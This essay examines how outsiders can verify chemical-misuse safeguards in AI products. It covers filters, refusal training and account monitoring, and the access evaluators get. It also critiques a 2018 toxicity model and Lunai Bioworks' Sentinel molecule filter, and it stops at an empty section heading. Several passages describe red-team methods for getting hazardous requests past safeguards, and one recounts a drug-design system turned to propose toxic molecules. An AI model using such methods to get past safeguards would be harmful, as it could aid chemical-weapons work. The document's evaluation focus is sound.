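# Independent verification of chemical-misuse safeguards in commercial AI products

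## Chemical-misuse safeguards and what it takes to verify one

Chemical-misuse safeguards are measures that keep an AI product from helping someone make or use a chemical weapon. They include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, software that blocks dangerous answers, and rules about who may use the product. AI companies describe these measures mainly in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. Independent verification means someone outside the company checks whether these descriptions are true.

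The company holds most of the evidence, and some of it has to stay private. The usual reasons, given in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), are that safety information can help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting problem: a company's statements may draw on inside knowledge but come from an interested party, while outside assessors may have no conflict of interest but lack the access they need to judge the risk.

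Two kinds of AI product raise the problem of chemical misuse. General chatbots and agents (models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) are trained on very large bodies of text and can handle thousands of subjects, including chemistry. Specialised chemistry tools are trained on data about molecules, and they propose new structures or predict properties such as toxicity. These tools are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate work and harm. A drug company might use toxicity predictions to discard poisonous candidates early, but someone who wants to cause harm could use the same predictions to find poisonous molecules.

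A tool that returns a structure or a number can't decline a request in conversation as a chatbot can, so its safeguards look different. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers biological tools of this kind. The forum, an industry body of large AI developers, found that access controls were widely used for these tools and data filtering was increasingly common, while refusal training and monitoring existed only in theory. Refusal training remained theoretical because developers struggle to say what a "dangerous output" would be. Chemistry tools pose a similar problem, and Sentinel, a commercial molecule filter trained on private data, is one attempt to solve it.

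### The layers of protection

Developers of general models rarely rely on one measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this approach as defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. But an outsider cannot assume that a given product has every layer. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found refusal training and automated filtering in the safety frameworks of all its members, data filtering and monitoring of user behaviour in only some, and identity checks still at the proposal stage. By August 2026 *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, listed access control among current practices.

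Before training a model, developers can use **training data filtering**, in which keyword lists and automated classifiers remove documents that could teach dangerous skills. But the same knowledge often has good uses, and a model may also infer a missing piece from harmless material. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they can only question the finished model. If it answers poorly, it may never have learned the material, may have learned to decline, or may have made a mistake. The vendor can tell these apart far more easily. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list what the vendor could disclose to evaluators, including the topics it excluded, the share of dual-use material in the data and an estimate of how much the filters missed.

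The next layer is **trained refusals**. Developers train the model further (fine-tune it) on examples of requests it should turn down, and reward the responses that human or AI raters prefer. This is the layer that anyone with an account can observe, though only for the questions they ask. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capability in place. To see that capability, a tester needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse and which only the vendor can supply.

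**Input and output filters** check the requests sent to a model and the answers it produces. A typical filter is a second model that estimates the probability that a request or answer contains hazardous material, and blocks it if that probability exceeds a threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical product in which one classifier checks each request and another reviews the request and answer together. A user who gets no answer often cannot tell whether the model or a filter stopped it. The vendor knows the threshold, the filter's design and its measured error rates.

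**Account monitoring** looks for patterns over time. In the hypothetical product, repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Outsiders can observe only what happens to their own accounts, and because a diligent tester looks much like a misuser, they may be banned before they finish testing. Clymer and colleagues therefore split the test in two. In the main test, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how large the penalty should be. An ordinary user cannot run this test because the vendor has to switch off the bans.

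The last layer is **vetted access**, which gives verified researchers or institutions capabilities that the general public does not get. It can reduce the burden on the other layers, since a toxicologist with checked credentials does not have to get requests through a filter, but checking credentials is difficult and creates a barrier for legitimate users. Outsiders can read the published entry rules and apply, but they cannot learn whom the vendor admitted or what those people did with their access.

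Stacking layers of safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss one hazardous request in ten and their failures are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If the same requests get past both, they still miss one in ten. Someone who tests the finished product measures the combined miss rate but learns little about which case applies. That measurement also goes out of date. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has a separate category called maintenance safeguards for measures that keep the other protections effective. Clymer and colleagues imagine a product whose developer updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. With changes that frequent, a test result is hard to use without a date and a version number.

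### Capability, safeguards and remaining risk

Vendors often treat three separate claims as one: that the model lacks the capability to help with chemical misuse, that the safeguard works, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. A refusal in a chat window is only weak evidence that the safeguard works, and it does not support the other two claims, even though it seems to.

A capability evaluation tests what a model could do for a misuser if no safeguard stopped it, and it provides the evidence that a model lacks a capability. The tester therefore needs the helpful-only version with the filters off. Charnock and colleagues warn that the guardrails on a public product can hide how capable the model is. Even with the right version, a low score may reflect a hurried test. Evaluators who get one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually lack the time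 to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Another kind of evidence is uplift, or how much better people do a task with the AI than without it.

Once a capability evaluation shows that the model could give meaningful help with chemical misuse, the vendor can no longer argue that the model is incapable and has to rely on its protections instead. A safeguard evaluation tests whether those protections work. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers first state what the safeguards must achieve, against which kinds of misuser and under what assumptions, because otherwise it is unclear what result would count as a failure. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence on them, plans regular reassessment and decides whether all this is enough. The institute wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer gathered.

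Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, describe in detail how to gather the evidence. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people authorised to try to make the system fail, tries to get the requests answered despite the safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. This curve is more informative than a pass rate because nearly any safeguard fails given enough effort, and what matters is whether the effort required would deter a misuser.

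Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on facts about the world as well as the product. In the same design, the developer estimates two things: how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, and how much work novices are willing to put in. Together these give an expected level of harm. The developer makes the estimate once for a world without the AI assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant, where the red team's curves show how much time the safeguards add:

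*added risk = expected harm with the safeguarded assistant − expected harm without the assistant*

If the result of the calculation stays below a threshold, the developer releases the product. Much of the input is judgement, including surveys of experts. The calculation also covers only "novices", people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the developer has to argue separately that the assistant adds no serious risk when people with more expertise use it. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and an outsider could accept every measurement but still object that the company has chosen how much danger other people should bear.

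According to the Frontier Model Forum's (2025) report on third-party assessments, developers typically assess capabilities and mitigations in two separate stages, and outsiders can contribute to either. A reader of a system card can reasonably ask which stages an outside tester took part in.

### Missed misuse and blocked science

A safeguard can fail by letting misuse through or by blocking legitimate chemistry work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that filters may produce many false positives and block legitimate scientific queries. Lowering a filter's threshold for blocking reduces the first error but increases the second. A filter that blocked every chemistry question would miss no misuse, but it would also block every legitimate question.

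Because misuse is rare, even a filter with a low false alarm rate (the share of harmless items it wrongly flags) can block far more harmless requests than hazardous ones. In a hypothetical case, a product receives a million chemistry requests, ten of them from people who mean harm. A filter that catches 90% of hazardous requests and has a false alarm rate of 1% stops nine of the ten, but it also blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, more than a thousand for each hazardous one. A vendor would need to report both rates to show how well the filter catches hazardous requests and whether chemists can still use the product.

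AUROC is a summary score that gives the chance that a model scores a random hazardous item above a random harmless one. It averages over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how the product behaves at the threshold the vendor chose. Results also depend on the test items. A test full of easy harmless items, such as cake recipes, produces a misleadingly low false alarm rate because few filters will flag them. Questions from pesticide researchers, or from doctors who treat poisoning, are a better test. If the developer has seen the items beforehand, it can tune the filter to them, so some evaluators keep a holdout set of test items that they never release.

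Outsiders can study wrongful refusals more easily than missed misuse. Without special access, working chemists can record how often a product blocks their ordinary questions. Measuring missed misuse requires hazardous test items, the expertise to judge whether an answer would really help someone cause harm, and, in practice, the vendor's permission. Even the vendor has no full count of real cases, because nobody can count the misuse that no safeguard layer flagged.

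### Degrees of independence and access

*FLARE-AI (2026)*, a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluations on a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent). Evaluations of safeguards also need a scale for access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which the tester sends requests and reads the answers; grey-box access, in which the tester also sees some of the internals, such as how the filters responded to each request; and white-box access, in which the tester can examine the whole system directly, including the filters. They treat information and time separately from access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week.

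A vendor testing its own safeguards has the best access but the least independence. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

A **paid contractor** offers an outside view but is paid by the vendor. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consultancy Accenture for work that includes testing model safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. A paid evaluator can still be independent, in the sense used here, if the vendor does not control it and its pay does not depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum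 Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, also rules out other significant business between the evaluator and the vendor. A consultancy that helps clients deploy AI will probably find that condition harder to meet than a nonprofit would.

An **evaluator with inside access** works within the company with privileges similar to an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began to receive such access at Anthropic in October 2026, but it could not publish everything it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which does not concern chemistry, gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside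 assessors in November, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Evaluators with inside access also may not examine chemical safeguards. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that such work cover at least the monitoring and security of companies' internal AI agents and the alignment of their models, which makes checking the filters on a public product optional.

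A **government institute** has no commercial stake in the release. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. They add that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep pace with the industry. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) now has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, working on common methods. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new tools and significant model updates as occasions to test again.

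The company usually sets the terms for contractors and nonprofits alike, which is a weakness of both. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in or pays, and that developers largely decide what gets tested and what becomes public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on the protocols or scope of such assessments, or on how evaluators should disclose results.

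Outsiders with ordinary accounts can test a product's safeguards without an invitation. They far outnumber any company's staff and can respond quickly when a problem appears. They test the public version of the product, where they face all the layers of safeguards at once, and limits on requests per account can leave them with too few results for a statistically sound estimate. A harmful answer is good evidence that the safeguards failed on that occasion, but a long run of refusals is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

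## Toxicology data and why outsiders often cannot see it

Unlike a chatbot's filter, which works on words, a filter for molecules must predict from chemical structure alone whether a chemical is dangerous. It is trained on records of earlier tests, so anyone who wants to check the filter needs to know what those records contain. Outsiders cannot see them for Sentinel because its training data are private.

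Toxicology data are test records that typically give the chemical, the kind of test, the dose and the result. Some tests use live animals, while others expose cells or single proteins in a laboratory dish. Regulators and companies also reduce the results to classifications, such as "irritates the eyes" or "toxic if swallowed". Classifications suit machine learning because they are uniform, but a yes-or-no label doesn't show how strong the effect was or how closely the tests agreed.

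### Who holds the data

The American government publishes a good deal of toxicology data. The Environmental Protection Agency runs a programme called ToxCast, and several federal agencies jointly run another called Tox21. Both use automated laboratory tests to screen chemicals quickly, and the agencies release the results in searchable databases. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health ran a public competition to predict Tox21 results.

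The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) holds the largest public collection of toxicity tests. A European Union law called REACH requires companies to register safety information on their chemicals with the agency, which puts much of it online. In *Global analysis of publicly available safety data for 9,801 substances*, Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016) converted the collection into a database that software could search. It covered 9,801 substances and 816,048 study documents.

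Drug, pesticide and consumer-goods companies hold decades of unpublished toxicology results. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery firm, said when announcing a government grant that only in-house specialists at each large company can readily use these data, while small firms and academics rely on public and commercial databases and their own results. The firm has an interest in saying so because it licenses toxicity models to companies that want predictions without assembling the data themselves.

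Companies release some of their archives. ECHA (2023) reported in May that a pilot project led by the European drug industry's federation had made available 517 previously unpublished tests on 94 substances, more than double the amount available a year earlier. That is still only about 1% of the number of substances in the 2016 database.

Companies' main commercial reason for withholding toxicology data is that tests cost money and rivals can use the results for free. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade body, points out that REACH protects the data companies submit when they register a chemical, but has no clear rule for data they submit in other procedures. It argues that publishing this other data could lead to free riding and unfair competition. The argument has some force, since a company has less reason to pay for a study if it expects to lose the study's value.

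A common compromise is to publish a summary and keep the full study report private. EDF (2019), an American environmental advocacy group, reported that it had used summaries on ECHA's website to dispute a key conclusion in the EPA's assessment of a pigment called PV29. It later found that small deletions had removed the information it cited from two of the summaries. EDF could show this only because it could compare the new versions with the originals. An outsider who relies on a summary needs at least a dated copy, and even then cannot tell whether the summary fairly represents the study.

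### When the reason is danger

The other reason for withholding is that toxicology data and methods are dual-use. The best-known example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals itself, which in 2022 published the result of a thought experiment in which it turned its commercial drug-design system to harmful ends. The system proposed some 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours. The firm had prepared the exercise for a Swiss conference on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

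According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow down the results or test any of the molecules. Their published commentary left out details of the method, but the journal's reviewers could see them and so could check the work on behalf of other readers. This is probably as open as such a result can be, but other readers have to trust reviewers whose names they do not know.

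The authors recommended that developers put toxicity models behind an API, which lets users send requests without receiving the software, and share code and data only on request. They also suggested waiting lists so that developers could check users' credentials. Ekins, the firm's chief executive, told Scientific American that a developer could limit how many molecules a user generates at once. Other proposals included a code of conduct for companies, better ethics training for science students and a hotline for reporting misuse. As with account bans, independent evaluators would need separate arrangements.

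Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, objected that a computer design is far from a weapon. She told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice, and she thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons development easier. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied in effect that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules and their toxicity was only predicted. The figure shows how easy the design step has become but gives little indication of how hard the later steps are.

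### The OECD principles

Even without the data, an outsider can ask whether a toxicity model meets a published standard. Toxicologists have had one since November 2004, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also issues guidelines for animal tests, adopted five principles for validating QSAR models. QSAR stands for quantitative structure–activity relationship, and a QSAR model predicts a chemical's effects from its structure. As *Predictive QSAR Models for the Toxicity of Disinfection Byproducts* lists the principles, a model should have:

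1. a defined endpoint, meaning the effect it predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which its predictions hold;
4. suitable statistics on its fit to the training data, its stability and its power to predict;
5. an explanation of the mechanism, if possible.

*Validation of QSAR models for legislative purposes* notes that many vendors of commercial models do not disclose the algorithm, for business reasons, and suggests that only a legal decision would change this. It also warns that even a clearly named endpoint can cover data from different experimental protocols. The mechanism is the hardest item to supply, which is why the OECD asks for it only where possible. *In Silico Prediction of Chronic Oral Reference Doses for PIANO Target Analytes* (2026) reports that its model for estimating safe doses meets the other four principles,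 but that the structural features it uses cannot be linked to the predicted doses by any physical, chemical or biological mechanism.

European regulators assess QSAR models and predictions using a checklist that they complete themselves. ECHA has told companies that they may work through the checklist on their own but need not attach a completed copy to their registrations. Regulators can demand the information they need to complete it, but members of the public cannot. Publication alone may not help the public much, since most published models are not usable in practice, according to Belfield et al. (2025), who observe that the literature may contain thousands of them.

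### Applicability domain

For a misuse filter, the applicability domain is the most important of the five. Dutschmann et al. (2023) quote a standard definition of the domain as the range of chemical structures and responses where a model predicts with a given reliability. The model will usually still return a number for a chemical outside that range, but nobody knows how reliable that number is.

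A model's domain can be small. *QSAR models for reproductive toxicity and endocrine disruption in regulatory use* applied several models to a list of 57,014 organic chemicals and counted a chemical as outside the domain if the software gave any warning, such as one about an unfamiliar fragment in the molecule. Under this strict rule, the models for reproductive toxicity covered 43% to 56% of the list.

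Drug-design software exists to propose molecules that nobody has made, so a filter attached to it will often meet unfamiliar structures. The vendor has to decide whether to let these through, which may release hazardous molecules, or block them, which deprives chemists of much of what they bought the software for. An outsider can ask which choice the vendor made, but cannot easily tell which structures the filter can judge reliably, because that depends on the training data. *Data Exploration for Target Predictions Using Proprietary and Publicly Available Data Sets* compared the drug company Bayer's own data with ChEMBL, a public database, and found substantial differences in the kinds of chemicals they covered. A tester who picks molecules from public sources may therefore be testing a model trained on private data mostly where it is weak, or mostly where it is strong, without knowing which.

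### Why a random split can flatter a model

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy by training it on part of their data and testing it on the rest. The simplest way to split the data is at random. This works well when the items are unrelated, but chemicals come in families because chemists make many small variations on a useful molecule.

Suppose a family of chemicals has ten members with similar effects, and the developer randomly assigns each chemical, with a one-in-five chance of holding it back from training. If one member is held back, the probability that the other nine are too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The model has therefore almost certainly trained on a close relative of the held-back chemical and can score well by repeating that relative's label. It cannot do this for a chemical from a family that was absent from its training data.

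Duplicate records make the problem worse because the model may train on the same chemicals it is tested on. Models built on uncurated toxicity data have shown correct classification rates 7–24% higher than models built on cleaned data, an apparent advantage caused by duplicates. A tougher test holds back whole chemical families from training or uses chemicals from a source not used in training. *Validation of QSAR models for legislative purposes* calls for external validation on an independent series of data. When the training data are private, only the vendor can hold back whole families or confirm that an outsider's test chemicals were absent from the training set.

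### The dispute over the 2018 model

In *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)*, published in July 2018, Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues reported a model that they said outperformed animal tests. The last-named author was Thomas Hartung, a toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University. Azvolinsky's news report, *Software-Based Chemical Screen Could Minimize Animal Testing*, gave the figures that became well known: the software predicted animal results with 87% accuracy, while repeating the animal tests gave the same answer only 81% of the time.

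The model automates read-across, in which toxicologists judge an untested chemical by similar chemicals that have been tested. For each of 74 hazards and properties, it finds the most similar chemical known to have that hazard or property and the most similar chemical known not to have it. It combines these similarities with any existing data on the chemical itself. Its database covered 80,908 chemicals and drew on the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), the public database PubChem and the US National Toxicology Program.

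Alves, Tropsha and colleagues published a critical comment in the same journal, *Toxicological Sciences*. *Missing the Difference Between Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in RASAR Versus Traditional QSAR*, the developers' reply, distinguished their method from the older models. A critic who had only the 2018 paper could test much of the claim, starting with the two percentages.

Both are averages of balanced accuracy over six kinds of test, as Hartung's later summary, *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* (2019), makes clear. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity (the share of toxic chemicals that a test catches) and specificity (the share of harmless ones that it clears):

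*balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2*

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. In one of the paper's data sets, 14,794 of 15,760 chemicals damaged the eyes, so a model that classified every chemical as harmful would be right 94% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

The table below gives the paper's figures as percentages. Where Luechtefeld and colleagues list two animal tests for the same hazard, the table shows the one with more retested chemicals.

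| Hazard | Sensitivity, repeat animal test | Sensitivity, model | Specificity, repeat animal test | Specificity, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic if swallowed | 87 | 94 | 97 | 86 |
| Toxic through the skin | 65 | 89 | 91 | 94 |
| Skin irritation or corrosion | 68 | 98 | 83 | 75 |
| Eye irritation | 75 | 99 | 92 | 70 |
| Skin allergy | 70 | 80 | 95 | 96 |
| Genetic damage | 51 | 76 | 97 | 92 |
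| Average | 69 | 89 | 92.5 | 85.5 |

The averages do come to 81% and 87%, but the model outperforms a repeated animal test only at identifying toxic chemicals. It wrongly flagged 14.5% of harmless ones on average, compared with 7.5% for the animal test. For eye irritation, the figures were 30% and 8%. A regulator might accept that trade-off, but it would be a serious problem for a filter that screens mostly harmless molecules.

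The two percentages also cover different chemicals and use different standards of comparison. The animal figure compares one test with another on the few hundred chemicals that laboratories had tested repeatedly, most of them harmless. For genetic damage, the data included only eight positive compounds, though excluding that hazard changes the averages little, to 82% and 88%. The model's figure compares its predictions with official classifications of thousands of chemicals. Experts base these classifications on all the evidence, which the authors acknowledge is one reason a model can beat a single animal test. Some of that evidence is itself read-across, so the model's score may partly reflect agreement with experts who used similar reasoning.

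The team split the data at random into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four. Close relatives of a held-back chemical could therefore be in the training data and make it easier to predict. The team's results suggest this help could be substantial, since 1,387 labelled chemicals were enough to provide similar neighbours across a list of about 33,000. The team also calculated the similarities once, before splitting the data, because doing so took so much computation. A held-back chemical could therefore have influenced the training, for instance by serving as the nearest known hazard to a chemical in the training set.

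The model would lose another advantage with a new molecule. When it predicted eye irritation, it could use the chemical's own record on skin corrosion, which was a strong predictor. Its inputs excluded the answer and labels that would give it away, but a new molecule has no record on anything. The paper still puts the applicability domain at 100% because the model made a prediction for every chemical. By the definition Dutschmann et al. quote, that shows only that the model always gives an answer. A simpler version, which made no prediction in borderline cases, covered between 73% and 88% of chemicals, depending on the hazard.

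A critic could find all these weaknesses in the published paper, but needed the data to measure their effect. ECHA let people download its registration data but not republish it, and the authors offered their assembled database for collaborative projects by agreement with ECHA. A sceptic could collect the source data again, but would then be testing a different database. Without the original, outsiders could not count the duplicates, find out how many classifications rested on read-across, or repeat the test with whole families held back.

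The restriction was only partly the authors' choice. They urged companies and regulators to publish more data in usable form. They quoted ECHA's advice that a company needs permission to use protected data on one substance to assess another, but not to make a QSAR prediction. Under those rules, a company can sell predictions based on data it may not share with critics. Three authors had commercial ties. Luechtefeld and Marsh were affiliated with ToxTrack, a spin-off company, and the third worked for Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which offered the models as part of a software product.

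The 2018 paper said that formal validation with an American inter-agency committee was under way, and in 2019 Hartung wrote that agencies and companies were still evaluating the model. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a later article from the same group, reports that a new version handles applicability domains more explicitly and that Australia's new chemicals legislation includes the method. It also describes the model's potency estimates as non-validated. A misuse filter would depend heavily on potency, because a yes-or-no toxicity model can put a mildly poisonous chemical and a lethal one in the same class.

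## Sentinel, a commercial molecule filter trained on private data

Lunai Bioworks, a small American drug-discovery and biodefence company, markets Sentinel as a filter that stops AI models from designing new chemical weapons. The company has described the product mainly in press releases, which document what Lunai claims and when but are poor evidence of whether Sentinel works.

Much of the research comes from BioSymetrics, a subsidiary of Lunai Bioworks. Lunai bought BioSymetrics in April 2025 and changed its name from Renovaro that August, according to its *Quarterly Report (Form 10-Q)* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

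### A year of announcements

On 9 September, Lunai Bioworks (2025) announced the launch of a platform that adds toxicity predictions to the workflow of large language models. The company promised that the platform would identify toxic drug candidates early and guard against the use of generative AI to design hazardous compounds. The predictions drew on thousands of tests on zebrafish. Under the heading "Key investment highlights", the company described these data as exclusive and said its technology created a "strong moat" against competitors.

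On 30 October, Lunai Bioworks (2025) reported an AUROC of 0.94 for a model that identifies compounds with one of the effects of nerve agents.

Lunai Bioworks (2026) announced the "deployment" of Sentinel on 27 January. The company said that developers could embed Sentinel in language models and scientific models to check molecules in real time and flag or block those it linked to hazardous mechanisms. Lunai had trained the underlying model on about 550 million public chemical structures, then fine-tuned it on private biological and toxicological data. It claimed that Sentinel could detect that a new molecule is dangerous even without a public record of its toxicity, which a keyword filter cannot do.

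Lunai Bioworks (2026) published a second version of the announcement the same day, opening with warnings about AI and biological weapons from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Both versions cite Amodei and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI and present Sentinel as an answer to their concerns. Neither version claims that Anthropic or OpenAI uses or endorses the product, though a hurried reader might infer a business connection.

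In April, Lunai Bioworks (2026) reported that BioSymetrics had an unnamed biotechnology company as a paying partner for a multi-year defence project, which Lunai called its first defence collaboration to bring in revenue. BioSymetrics would test chemicals that act on the nervous system and predict how they work. The deal suggests that someone outside the company values its tests and models, but screening chemicals for a defence project is a different task from filtering an AI product's outputs.

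On 16 September, a year after the launch, Lunai Bioworks (2026) shared results from a technical case study under a headline about demonstrating chemical-risk screening for generative AI. The study is first-party evidence because BioSymetrics conducted it.

Lunai therefore announced a launch, then a deployment, then a demonstration. A buyer would normally want to see a demonstration before using a product, although a company can also demonstrate one that customers already use.

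### How the filter reaches a decision

Sentinel uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, to process chemical structures. According to Lunai Bioworks, an encoder gives each molecule a position in an "embedding space". This position, called an embedding, is a long list of numbers, and the model is trained to give similar numbers to molecules with something in common. The model then estimates whether a molecule's position is close to those of chemicals with harmful effects. If so, Sentinel can flag or block the output.

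The 550 million figure counts chemical structures, and a structure without a test result has no toxicity label. A model trained on structures alone learns which arrangements of atoms are common and which molecules resemble each other, much as a language model learns grammar from unlabelled text. Most of what Sentinel has learned about harm must therefore come from the private data. Lunai did not give the size of that data in January, and the closest available figure is the "thousands" of fish tests it mentioned in September.

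Lunai Bioworks' *Biodefense at the Speed of Emerging Threats*, a page on its website, describes the fish tests. Staff expose zebrafish embryos to a chemical and film them while a series of lights goes on and off. Software turns the film into a trace of the embryos' activity and compares it with traces from known chemicals. If the new trace resembles that of a known nerve poison, the company classifies the chemical as potentially neurotoxic.

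A test on a whole animal can reveal effects that a test on a single protein would miss. But many useful medicines also act on the nervous system and probably change how the embryos move. Lunai Bioworks has its own programmes in epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. A misuse filter has to tell a promising epilepsy drug from a poison, which is harder than telling either from an inert chemical.

Lunai's boldest claim is that its private data lets Sentinel make "higher-confidence predictions" about entirely new molecules. Higher confidence does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, and these molecules may lie outside the model's applicability domain.

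### What the score of 0.94 measured

The October figure concerns acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's chemical messengers after a nerve has sent its signal. Compounds that block the enzyme, including nerve agents such as sarin, are called inhibitors. Lunai Bioworks tested how well its model could separate inhibitors from inactive compounds. A score of 0.94 means the model would rank a random inhibitor above a random inactive compound 94 times in 100.

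The figure came from a model that worked on chemical features, although the release's headline credits "AI and Zebrafish Data". Lunai trained the model on public sources and on its own screening results for neuroactive compounds, which may include fish tests. The company left observing predicted inhibitors in zebrafish to "future phases".

A score of 0.94 is good for a single biological activity, but Lunai did not say how many of the inactive compounds were close relatives of known inhibitors, which are the hardest to classify. If the company split its data at random, near-duplicates in the training data may also have raised the score, as they probably did for the 2018 toxicity model.

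A model that scored perfectly on this task would still not be a good misuse filter. Several standard Alzheimer's drugs and many insecticides block the same enzyme, so a filter that stopped every inhibitor would obstruct ordinary medical and agricultural research. It would also miss mustard gas and chlorine, which injure people in other ways. Like other yes-or-no models, it would treat a weak inhibitor and a lethal one alike.

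Lunai says that Sentinel also screens for other hazards, including chemicals that kill cells. The 0.94 figure does not cover them. It dates from October, and when Lunai announced Sentinel in January, it did not say whether the October model was part of the product, so Sentinel could perform better or worse than that figure.

A filter that sorts a list of compounds correctly may still fail to protect an AI product. There, it has to find the molecule in the model's output, score it in time and act on the score, and any of these steps can fail. A chatbot's answers also include advice about procedures and equipment, which a score for molecules does not measure. Lunai would need a test of the whole product, with the filter running inside it, to show that Sentinel prevents misuse.

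### From a score to a million outputs

AUROC does not depend on how rare hazardous molecules are. As an illustration, suppose a filter with an AUROC of 0.94 for hazardous molecules screens a million molecules from an AI model, 100 of which are hazardous. Suppose also that the scores of harmless and hazardous molecules each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. Lunai has not reported that Sentinel's scores follow this pattern.

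Let *d* be the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If someone draws one hazardous and one harmless molecule at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of *d* and a variance of 2. The chance that the hazardous molecule scores higher is therefore

*AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)*

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUROC of 0.94 gives a *d* of about 2.20.

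To catch 90% of the hazards, the vendor has to set the threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of the hazardous curve. This puts the threshold 0.92 standard deviations (2.20 − 1.28) above the centre of the harmless curve, and about 18% of harmless molecules score higher than that. The filter catches 90 hazards, misses 10 and raises about 180,000 false alarms, or roughly 2,000 for each hazard it catches.

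Other thresholds would give these results:

| Hazards caught (of 100) | Hazards missed | False alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 55% | about 550,000 |
| 90 | 10 | 18% | about 180,000 |
| 45 | 55 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 19 | 81 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, which chemists might tolerate, the filter misses more than half of the hazards. To catch 90% of them at that rate, it would need an AUROC of about 0.995. In this example, raising the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.995 would remove about 170,000 false alarms.

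These numbers depend on the assumptions. If hazards were ten times as common, there would still be about 200 false alarms for each hazard caught. The shape of the curves matters even more, and a customer can't tell it from the AUROC. For example, a filter could score 88% of hazards above every harmless molecule and scatter the other 12% at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC would also be 0.94 (0.88 plus half of 0.12), but it could catch 88% of hazards with no false alarms. To catch 90%, it would have to flag about 17% of harmless molecules.

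A false alarm also doesn't have to block anyone's work, because Sentinel can flag a molecule instead of blocking it. The customer could then ask a chemist to review it. But at one minute each, 180,000 flags would take 3,000 hours to review, and a minute is a short time to judge an unfamiliar molecule.

### What "deployment" leaves open

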